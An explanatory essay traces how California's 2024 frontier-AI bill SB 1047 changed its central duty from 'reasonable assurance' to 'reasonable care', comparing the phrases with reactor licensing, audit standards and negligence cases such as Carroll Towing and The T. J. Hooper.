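# How California's SB 1047 moved from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

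## The bill and the duty that was reworded

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put legal duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024, and senators Roth, Rubio and Stern joined as coauthors. Both houses of the Legislature passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost and ignored where people would use them.

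Until August, the bill's central duty was for a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not enable a catastrophe. After that, the duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid one. The two phrases come from different areas of law, and the choice between them affects how much a company must find out about a model before releasing it to the public.

Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to bring it forward and then campaigned for it. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, led the opposition. Both lists come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis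 for a hearing on 18 June. The analysis sided with the sponsors on the burden of compliance, calling the requirements "not onerous", partly because the big developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

### Which models, and which harms

The bill applied only to "covered models." AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the enrolled text (the version that went to the governor), gives two ways for a model to qualify. The usual way was to be trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model also qualified if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A company that did this fine-tuning became a developer with duties of its own.

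The bill covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so coverage depended on the price of computing. At 10^18 operations per dollar, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If a dollar bought twice as many operations, a training run would have had to exceed 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing threshold by regulation, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

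Wiener's first text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar figure. It covered models above the 10^26 threshold and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. A laboratory that matched that performance with a tenth of the computing would have been covered in February, but not from 5 June, when an amendment replaced the performance comparison with the $100 million test. Both versions were meant to cover very few models. In June 2024, the Assembly committee's staff described the target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

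The harms were just as select. In the enrolled text a "critical harm" was one that a covered model caused or "materially enabled" by any of these routes:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for, with mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
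- conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, again with mass casualties or $500 million of damage
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Biased hiring software and bad medical advice to one patient were therefore matters for other laws. The drafters also left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, such as from a library book, on the view that a model adds little by repeating it.

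The bill's scope also directly affected testing, because the developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of the model, copies joined to other software, and copies that others had fine-tuned below the threshold. A company that published its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then download and alter) had to consider what strangers might do with them.

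### The safety and security protocol

No version of SB 1047 specified a test that a model had to pass or put a number on the "unreasonable risk" at which release became unlawful. A building code, by comparison, specifies the load that a floor must bear.

Instead, each developer had to write its own safety and security protocol before training began. By definition, the protocol covered how the developer would manage risk across the model's whole life, and the developer had to comply with it to train the model, run it or give outsiders access to it. In the enrolled text, the protocol had to identify a testing procedure, explain how that procedure dealt with later modifications of the model, and state when the developer would shut the model down completely. The requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. Named senior staff were responsible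 for compliance, the company had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

After training and before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

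The state would therefore judge companies against plans they had written themselves. The wording that set how good those plans had to be mattered a lot, which is why the August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was worth fighting over.

### What testing before release involves

A dangerous-capability test is an attempt to find out whether a model can do a particular harmful thing or help a person do it. For cyberattacks, testers can place the model in a mock-up of a company's network and see whether it breaks in. For biological weapons, nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use stand-ins, which never match the harm exactly. For example, they have the model find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or they compare how far novices get on a harmless task with and without the model's help.

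The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is how hard the testers try to draw out what the model can do. A model that fails when someone simply types in a question may succeed with better instructions, a hundred attempts instead of one, a web browser and a code editor, or a little more training on examples of the task. If a model has learned to decline questions about pathogens, a low score on a pathogen test may reflect its refusals rather than what it knows, and anyone who can remove the refusals gets the knowledge. Serious testers therefore try to remove them before testing.

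Wiener's first version of the bill counted a dangerous ability even if it "would not manifest but for fine tuning and posttraining modifications" by outside experts trying to demonstrate it. The developer's protocol had to describe in detail how its tests took such expert efforts into account. This was a demanding standard of elicitation because it covered what skilled people could get the model to do, regardless of its default behavior. By July, the clause about experts had been removed. The enrolled text required developers only to explain how their testing procedure assessed "the risks associated with post-training modifications".

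A single success in a test of this kind proves that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get the model to do it with the methods and time they had.

If testers make 300 independent attempts with one method and every one fails, they can be about 95% confident that the model's true success rate with that method is below 1%. But a model that succeeds once in 200 tries would fail all 300 attempts more than a fifth of the time, and that success rate is high enough to matter once the model has thousands of users. New methods are a harder problem, because no number of failed attempts with one method can bound the success rate of a technique that somebody invents six months after release.

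A developer whose tests find no problems still cannot be sure that its model is safe. Legislators who make release depend on testing have to decide how the law should treat that uncertainty.

### Twelve texts

The legislature printed the bill in twelve versions. The table lists each one with the votes members took while it was the current text. Dates and votes come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative tracker. The wording comes from the official digests of each version, reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). In the early versions, a "hazardous capability" was roughly the ability to enable a critical harm.

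| Version (2024) | Change to the standard | Votes while it was current |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, introduced | Starting point: "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability in the model; "reasonable assurance" from the protocol | None |
| 20 March | None | Senate Judiciary, 2 April: 9–0 |
| 8 April | None | None |
| 16 April | None in substance; "positive safety determination" becomes "limited duty exemption" | Senate Governmental Organization, 23 April: 11–0 |
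| 30 April | None | Senate Appropriations, 16 May: 5–0 |
| 16 May | None | Full Senate, 21 May: 32–1 |
| **5 June** | **"Reasonable assurance" replaces "reasonably exclude", with a definition** | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, 18 June: 8–0 |
| **20 June** | **Exemption dropped; the assurance now concerns unreasonable risk of critical harm** | Assembly Judiciary, 2 July: 9–1 |
| 3 July | None | Assembly Appropriations, 15 August: 11–3 |
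| **19 August** | **"Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"** | None |
| 22 August | None | Full Assembly, 28 August: 48–16; Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 29 August: 30–9 |
| 3 September, enrolled | None | Governor's veto, 29 September |

When the Senate first passed the bill, the text still included "reasonably exclude." By the time the bill returned to the floor in late August, the standard was reasonable care. "Reasonable assurance" was the only test for eleven weeks in between, while the bill was in committee, so neither full house ever voted on that version.

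The Senate's votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, after the duty had softened, but the increase is weak evidence of how senators viewed the new wording. Seven senators were absent for the May vote, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and by August the amendments had changed the enforcement provisions and the regulator as well as the standard. The industry's campaign had also had all summer to influence senators.

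### Showing and behaving

A duty of this kind can concern either what a developer can show or how it behaves. A company might run every test its competitors run, bring in outside experts and find nothing alarming, while its own scientists say the tests are too weak to settle whether the model is safe enough. That company would fail a duty to show that the model is safe enough, but it might well meet a duty to behave as a careful company would, even though the tests were weak.

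Over 2024, SB 1047 moved from requiring companies to show that their models were safe towards requiring them to act with care, though no version was purely one or the other. The February text already included rules of conduct, such as a duty to put reasonable safeguards in place. Every version also barred release where an unreasonable risk remained. That rule concerned the danger itself, so a company could test with great care and still break it.

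The February text of SB 1047 contained two tests, which applied to different things. The usual account, in which the bill moved from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, correctly describes what happened in August but is too simple as a history of the bill. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, gives this account, as does Nathan Calvin in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he was senior policy counsel.

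A developer could make a positive safety determination, which exempted it from most of the bill's other duties, if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that could not make that determination needed a protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" either that following it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that the developer's safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from one. A company could therefore fail to rule out the danger and still release its model lawfully, provided that its safeguards were good enough and no unreasonable risk remained.

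## What the two phrases mean in existing law

Lawyers had used both phrases for decades before Wiener introduced his bill. American regulators look for "reasonable assurance" when licensing nuclear reactors, as do accountants when auditing companies. "Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, which determines who pays after an accident.

### Licensing a reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. Before granting the license, the Atomic Energy Commission (whose licensing work later passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission) had to find that the reactor would provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." The Atomic Energy Commission's regulations turned this requirement into a finding of "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would not endanger the public.

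This test combines a level of danger with a level of confidence. The Commission would not accept "undue risk," a phrase that the D.C. Circuit treated as substantially equivalent to the Act's "adequate protection" in *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States*. Some risk was therefore always lawful, and "reasonable assurance" described how confident the Commission had to be that the risk was not undue. SB 1047 had the same structure for part of the summer of 2024, when it required reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

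In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much confidence counts as reasonable. In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build a breeder reactor, a fairly new type that produces more fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Commission's expert advisory committee wrote a report that the Court later described as "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety, but the Commission issued a provisional construction permit that August.

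Three labor unions objected to the permit. After long hearings, the Commission kept it in force, finding reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. The Commission said it would require greater assurance before letting the reactor operate. The unions argued that it had to be equally sure at both stages, and an appeals court agreed.

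The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice William Brennan wrote in the Court's opinion that the Commission necessarily made its first finding on incomplete information. Reactor technology was also changing so quickly that engineers might solve a problem during construction that had seemed unsolvable. "Reasonable assurance" could therefore mean different amounts of confidence, depending on what the Commission's finding allowed the company to do next.

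To get its operating license, the company had to file a full hazards report on the final design. The advisory committee had to investigate and report publicly, and the Commission had to hold hearings at which the unions could appear. Even with a license, the company could raise the reactor to its full 100,000 kilowatts only in steps, with a public hearing at each one. The case for safety also included eight safety rods that would drop in automatically to shut down a runaway reaction, and a steel building around the reactor that could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert witness thought at all likely.

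Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. The Commission had admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. It had only reasonable assurance that research would settle the question, one way or the other, before the reactor started up. Douglas wrote that the company would have spent millions by then, and that no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant." The majority relied on the government's and the company's concession that the Commission could give the investment no weight.

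Douglas's worry also applies to AI. A developer that has spent more than $100 million on training has a strong incentive to interpret its test results favorably, and under SB 1047 the developer itself would have decided whether to release the model.

### Auditing a company

Auditors use "reasonable assurance" mostly for judgments about the past. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies that sell shares to the American public. Its *AS 1000* (2024) requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud big enough to matter to investors. The standard defines reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance." Auditors reach it by reducing "audit risk," the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated financial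 statements, to "an appropriately low level," which the standard does not quantify.

Auditors cannot be certain because they check samples of transactions, depend partly on records the company supplies, and have to judge estimates such as how many customers will pay their bills. People who commit fraud also forge and hide evidence. *AS 1001*, an older PCAOB standard, cited the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud as its reasons for not requiring absolute assurance. *AU-C Section 200.06* (2019), a parallel rule from the accounting profession, refers to the "inherent limitations of an audit."

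The auditor must still do enough work to justify a high level of confidence. AS 1000 requires auditors to be independent of the company, to weigh evidence that supports or contradicts management, and to reject evidence that is "less than persuasive." They must also keep records so that reviewers can judge their work. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, even after working hard, must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the job.

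Under AS 1000, auditors reach reasonable assurance through "due professional care," which the standard defines partly as "acting with reasonable care and diligence." In auditing, then, reasonable care describes how auditors must work to achieve reasonable assurance.

### Who gives the assurance

In both fields, someone other than the company makes the finding. A government commission decides whether a reactor is safe enough to run. An outside auditor gives the opinion on financial statements, although management remains responsible for them. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged its own model.

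Auditors also have settled methods and written accounting rules against which to measure a misstatement. Developers testing a model for dangerous capabilities had no comparable rules in 2024. Reasonable assurance is not confined to mature fields, though, since the Lake Erie reactor was a fairly new design. The Commission dealt with the uncertainty by accepting less assurance before construction, but it would not let the reactor run until it had examined the finished reactor and made a definitive finding.

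### Reasonable care in California

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill." The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, listed this rule among the existing laws that would apply alongside the bill.

A negligence case has four elements: a duty of care owed by the defendant, a breach of that duty, harm to the plaintiff, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. The judge decides whether a duty exists. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the model instruction that judges read to juries, the plaintiff must prove the rest: that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The standard of proof is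 that each fact is "more likely to be true than not true," in the words of Aitken Law's *Products Liability in “Plain English”*.

Jurors decide whether there was a breach by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a law firm's copy of the jury instruction on this standard, states that failing to act can also be negligent. For products, jurors compare the defendant with a reasonably careful designer or manufacturer, according to the instruction that Maison Law quotes. Under that standard, they would compare an AI company with a reasonably careful one, which would know, for example, that further training can remove a model's refusals.

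*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an August 2024 explainer, presents this duty as one that developers already owe under ordinary accident law. That is broadly right, but the cases that the Judicial Council collects under its instruction show two limits that matter for AI:

- A defendant usually has no duty to protect people from what third parties do, unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Many of SB 1047's critical harms involve a third party, such as a terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon. A plaintiff could reply that the developer helped create the danger, since California courts do not let a person who put someone in peril rely on the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger.
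- In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that the defendant had no duty in negligence to guard against purely economic losses, meaning lost money without injury to people or property. A cyberattack could do $500 million of damage that is mostly of this kind.

By stating the developer's duty outright, SB 1047 would have spared the Attorney General much of the argument over whether a duty existed.

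### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947). The case began in January 1944, when men from a tug adjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. Six barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the previous evening.

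The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that the harbor was crowded, that wartime traffic kept crews moving barges in and out, and that someone was likely to do the work carelessly in the rush. He therefore thought it fair to require an attendant on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

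Few precautions remove a danger completely, so the strict comparison is between the burden and the harm the precaution prevents. If the precaution cuts the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, the rule becomes B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

A safety test prevents harm only if it finds a problem and the company acts on it. Let p be the probability that a model would cause a catastrophe if the company released it without the test. Let d be the probability that the test would reveal such a danger, if it exists, and lead the company to fix or withhold the model. A careful company runs the test when B < p × d × L, where B is the burden of testing and L is the loss from the catastrophe. A weak test has a small d, so under this formula the company has little reason to run it, and a clean result is little reason to trust the model.

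Hand used algebra to bring his idea "into relief." California's basic jury instruction on care does not include the formula, but jurors can weigh the same considerations without it.

### When everyone skips the precaution

A company sued for negligence may answer that it did what everyone else in its industry does. Hand had dealt with that defense fifteen years earlier, in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, toward New York when they met a gale off the New Jersey coast, and each lost a barge. Weather warnings by radio would have sent the tugs into shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, but neither had a working receiver.

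*Economics 319*, Whitney's college course page, reprints the passage in which Hand considers what other tug owners did. Only one company equipped its tugs with radios. The rest relied on their crews' private sets, and those on these two tugs were out of order. A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, so Hand held the tugs at fault even though most of the industry did not supply radios either. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that courts ultimately decide what is required, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." The citations in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* show that later judges have often quoted that passage.

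Custom still counts as evidence. Under New Mexico's model instruction, published on NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards is evidence of ordinary care but is not conclusive. California's courts take a similar approach. In *Dincau v. Tamayose* (1982), excerpted by Alexi, an appeals court approved an instruction under which jurors could consider custom but were not necessarily bound by it. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether harbor custom should decide if a barge needed an attendant at night.

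An AI company that runs the same tests as its competitors would therefore have a credible argument that it took reasonable care. The argument would be weaker if a better test were cheap and available, as radio was in 1928.

### Comparing the phrases

| | Reasonable assurance (reactors and audits) | Reasonable care (negligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A result, such as a reactor that poses no undue risk | The defendant's conduct |
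| Timing | Before the reactor runs or the auditor signs the opinion | Usually after someone suffers harm |
| Burden of proof | The applicant must satisfy the Commission; the auditor must gather enough evidence | The injured person must prove carelessness |
| Honest ignorance | Prevents the finding | Excuses the defendant if a careful search would not have found the danger |

Reasonable assurance concerns a result but does not guarantee it. An auditor can have good grounds for confidence and still miss a clever fraud. A later disaster therefore does not prove that a company lacked reasonable assurance, although it gives investigators a reason to check what evidence the company had.

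The difference in timing comes partly from how the duties are enforced. A tug owner has to be careful before the gale, but the barge owner can sue only after losing a barge. Legislators can impose a duty of care that doesn't depend on an accident, as SB 1047's final text did by requiring developers to take reasonable care before release. The duty also continues after a sale. The Judicial Council's instruction on recalls, *CACI No. 1223. Negligence*, cites a 1984 case in which a manufacturer learned of dangers in its machines once they were on the market. The court held that the jury could find a duty to warn customers, to fix the machines, or both.

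Legislators can also assign the burden of proof separately from the standard. In some design-defect cases, California already makes the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, once the plaintiff has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* reproduces that rule.

SB 1047 never required a license, so the Attorney General would have had to go to court under either wording. Under "reasonable assurance," the state could have argued that a company's evidence did not justify confidence in its model, while under "reasonable care," the state would have had to show that a careful company would have acted differently.

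Shouse Law, a California firm, explains that defendants in negligence cases cannot escape liability by proving that they were unaware of a danger if a reasonably prudent person would have been aware of it. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), people who control a property must also use reasonable care to discover unsafe conditions. If the same principle applied to AI models, a company that decided not to test its model could not defend itself by saying it didn't know what testing would have revealed. Ignorance would be an excuse only if the company had searched carefully and still not found the danger, and even then it would give the company no basis for reasonable assurance.

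According to the Senate committee's analysis, a developer that made a wrong positive safety determination in good faith would still have complied with the early versions of SB 1047 if it reported the error in time and stopped operating the model. This protection would not have covered a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination.

### Whether assurance is always stricter

Reasonable care requires more caution as the danger rises, so reasonable assurance is not always the harder standard to meet. A case in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 425. "Gross Negligence" Explained* requires caution "in proportion to the apparent risk." The instruction for electricity companies, *CACI No. 416. Amount of Caution Required in Transmitting Electric Power* (2023), requires them to be "very careful" with power lines wherever harm is reasonably probable.

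Under Hand's formula, harms as large as SB 1047's critical harms can justify very expensive precautions even when their probability is small. Withholding a model is also a precaution, so a company could breach a duty of care simply by releasing it.

Reasonable care can also require more than reasonable assurance does. A developer meets an assurance standard once it has good evidence that the risk is below the unreasonable level, and it can then stop adding safeguards. The Atomic Energy Act required the Commission to regulate experimental reactors, like the one on Lake Erie, only as much as defense and public safety demanded. Under Hand's formula, reasonable care requires a company to keep adding safeguards as long as each one prevents more expected harm than it costs, even if the model is already fairly safe.

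Reasonable assurance is stricter than reasonable care where safety is very expensive. The burden in Hand's formula can include the profits and benefits a company gives up by delaying a product, so a valuable enough model might justify some risk. The Commission could not consider the company's investment when deciding whether to let the reactor run.

An assurance standard is also stricter than a care standard when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. To show that a company was careless, an accuser needs some basis for saying that the probability was high enough to call for more precautions. To show reasonable assurance, the company needs some basis for saying that the risk is acceptably low. If the available tests are too weak to support either claim, the accuser would struggle to prove carelessness, and the company would struggle to show reasonable assurance.

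## February 2024: ruling out a hazardous capability

The first version of SB 1047, which the State of California printed on 7 February, required each developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a positive safety determination. To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A developer that could not do so could still train the model, but had to use safeguards during training and test the model afterwards.

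### What the developer had to exclude

The hazardous capabilities on the list were similar to the final bill's critical harms, but the harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model." A model that only repeated what a textbook explains therefore did not count. The comparison was with having no covered models at all, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's covered model that gave the same help. The 5 June text loosened this test so that help people could already get from exempted models no longer counted against a new model.

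The condition was a poor fit for models that act on their own. The Assembly privacy committee's staff gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. They wrote that the bill might not have covered this case, because the robot's creator could just as easily have carried out the attack with a knife.

The developer also had to rule out that the model "may come close" to a hazardous capability, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications. The bill did not quantify the margin. Suppose a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous once it can guide novices through eight of the ten steps in a laboratory procedure. A model that manages seven falls short of that threshold, but a better prompt might get it to eight. The developer would therefore have had to choose a lower cut-off, perhaps four or five steps, and justify it.

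Later modifications included further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. Accounting for further training alone would have been difficult. The Assembly staff cited OpenAI's statement that its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). According to leaked figures, which the staff warned might be unreliable, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. On those numbers, an outsider could begin to change the model's behavior with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used.

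### Before and after training

The February text gave developers two chances to make the determination:

1. Before training, a developer that could exclude a hazardous capability sent a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The certificate had to give the basis for the conclusion.
2. A developer that could not do so had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol. It could then start training, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
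3. After training, that developer had to test the model and decide again. If it could now make the determination, it had to send the division its reasons, its testing method and the results.
4. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, again provided that no unreasonable risk remained. Each year it had to report the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, and the risk that its protocol would fail to contain them.

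This sequence had two weak points. First, the report in the third step was due up to 30 days after release, so the state might have seen the test results only after the public had the model. Second, the duty to test after training applied only to models without a determination. A developer that had ruled out danger in advance did not have to check the finished model against its forecast, although it did have to re-evaluate its safeguards and the model's capabilities periodically.

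### What the tests had to do

A developer in the second step had to write its tests into the protocol before training began. The protocol had to:

- name specific tests, and the results that would be sufficient to exclude a hazardous capability with the safety margin included
- describe in detail how the testing included fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts who were trying to bring the capability out
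- describe how it allowed for post-training modifications in general, and for the margin
- give enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure.

The 16 April text added a requirement to address the possibility of people using the model to modify models or create another covered model in ways that might produce hazardous capabilities.

Naming the results in advance was probably the most useful of these requirements, because a worrying score is harder to explain away when the pass mark is already on file with the state. The developer could still amend its protocol, but it had to send the division the new version within ten business days, so lowering the pass mark after seeing the scores would have left a record.

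The bill required outside experts, but it let the developer choose them and did not specify how much time, computing power or access they should get. A week's work by two contractors and six months' work by a specialist laboratory would both have counted as expert fine-tuning, though they could easily have produced different results. A third party trying to repeat the tests would have needed the model as well as the instructions, and the bill did not guarantee access to the model.

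### Weaknesses that somebody had already found

On 3 April, the California Chamber of Commerce reported its objection that developers had to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury, although the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain." The Chamber was right if excluding a possibility means being certain, because testing cannot provide certainty. But the bill also stated when a determination was unreasonable, and that rule required much less than certainty.

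A determination was unreasonable if the developer failed to take account of "reasonably foreseeable" risks, or of foreseeable weaknesses in its testing, and the determination turned out to be inaccurate as a result. A weakness counted as foreseeable if, by the time the developer released the model, either of two groups had already identified it:

- any other developer of a comparable or comparably powerful model
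- the US AI Safety Institute (a federal testing body), the Frontier Model Division, or an independent standards or testing organization that one of those two had cited.

Suppose a developer made its determination in January and released its model in September. In July, a competitor found that a standard hacking test understated what models could do, because they performed far better with a code editor. If the first developer had relied on the same test, ignored the finding and turned out to be wrong about its model, its determination would have been unreasonable even though it was made in January, because reasonableness depended on what others knew at release.

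A developer that relied on an unreasonable determination still had to meet all the requirements it had skipped, such as the protocol and the security measures. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million excluding labor, that is up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones.

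This rule tied the legal duty to the state of testing knowledge, so the duty would have tightened as the field learned more. It was also stricter than ordinary negligence law in one respect, because a single comparable developer's discovery would have been enough to make a weakness foreseeable for everybody else. In *The T. J. Hooper*, by contrast, Judge Learned Hand had to decide for himself that tugs should carry radios.

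In another respect the rule was lenient. A determination was not unreasonable under this definition if it proved wrong because of a weakness that nobody had yet found. "Reasonably exclude the possibility" thus came close to meaning "exclude it with the best tests known at the time," which resembles a duty of care. This version of the bill had the most absolute wording, but it already contained some of the logic of the August version. The factors it listed for model jury instructions also referred to the state of the art.

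The rule did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so on a literal reading a company could be at fault for missing something that a rival knew and kept secret. The bill would have reduced that problem by having the division set up confidential forums where developers could share their practices. The list also left out academic researchers unless they belonged to a testing organization that one of the named bodies had cited. Another provision partly filled that gap by requiring developers to follow best practices that experts in universities and nonprofits generally recognized, but the 16 April amendments deleted those words.

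### From determination to exemption

The determination changed three times before the Assembly committee abolished it.

The first change protected developers that made good-faith errors. The February text has no such clause. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March version dates the clause to that amendment, and it also appears in the 8 April text. To be protected, a developer had to report its error within 30 days of finishing training. The clause helped a developer that had predicted a harmless model but found otherwise when training ended. It gave such a developer a reason to check quickly, although no rule required it to test, and it did not cover an error discovered a year later.

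The March clause could conflict with the rule on unreasonable determinations. An honest developer might miss a weakness that a competitor had already identified, and the bill did not make clear which rule then applied. The amendments of 16 April settled this in the developer's favor. An exemption that resulted from a good-faith error was not unreasonable if the developer reported the error properly and in time, even if the weakness was well known in the industry. Wiener mentioned the clarification at a later Senate hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

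The same amendments renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption." The new name was more accurate because the provision released developers from duties, while the old name suggested that somebody had certified the model as safe. Developers also no longer had to decide whether they qualified. The April text changed February's "shall determine" to "may determine," so a company could skip the determination and implement the safeguards. The commentary *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* said the exemption "mostly mirrors previous functionality but improves clarity", which is fair for the test itself. In the list of bodies whose findings counted, the amendments also replaced the AI Safety Institute with the federal agency that housed it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

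On 5 June, an amendment removed the words "reasonably exclude the possibility". For the next 15 days, a developer qualified for the exemption if it could "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The protocol's tests had to meet the same standard. The safety margin, the allowance for modifications and the outside experts stayed, so the amendment changed how confident the developer had to be but left the required testing almost untouched.

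### The catch-22

The change of wording did not satisfy the Chamber of Commerce, because its main complaint was now about timing. In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the Chamber argued that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could find out only by training and testing it. The Chamber said this put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all.

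The last step of that argument is wrong because no version of the bill made the exemption a condition of training. Even in February, when developers had to address the question, they could answer "no," train the model under safeguards, and then make a second decision based on tests of the actual model. By the time the committee quoted the letter, the question had been optional for two months.

The bill also offered a way to qualify without testing the new model. A developer could claim the exemption if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had the exemption, or than a smaller model not covered by the bill that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. By 8 April, the bill also required that the new model have no greater general capability than the one it was compared with. If one company trained the world's most powerful model under safeguards,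 tested it and earned the exemption, a second company planning a weaker model could then claim its own exemption before training.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted roughly this outcome. Its author expected that only a few organizations, perhaps three, would be building models that might not be strictly weaker than an exempted one. These organizations would have to take the precautions until they could reasonably claim the exemption.

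The comparison route had problems of its own:

- It required a forecast. A developer can estimate a model's general performance before training from the computing power and data it plans to use, but it may be wrong, and a higher score on just one relevant benchmark would have disqualified the model.
- The benchmarks measured general ability. A model trained heavily on biology could score below an exempted model on every general test and still be better at helping someone make a pathogen.
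- Mistakes could spread. If the first company's tests had missed a dangerous capability, every weaker model that relied on the comparison could have inherited the error.

Official help with the comparison would also have come late, because the bill gave the Frontier Model Division until 1 July 2026 to issue guidance on the benchmarks and thresholds for the exemption.

The Chamber had a point about the standard itself. The Atomic Energy Commission had accepted less assurance for building the Lake Erie reactor than for running it. SB 1047 also had two stages but applied the same test at both, so the exemption was hardest to justify when the developer knew least. The chance to qualify before training was nearly worthless to a company at the frontier. But a company that missed that chance lost little, because it only had to do what the bill expected of anyone building a model whose dangers were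 unknown.

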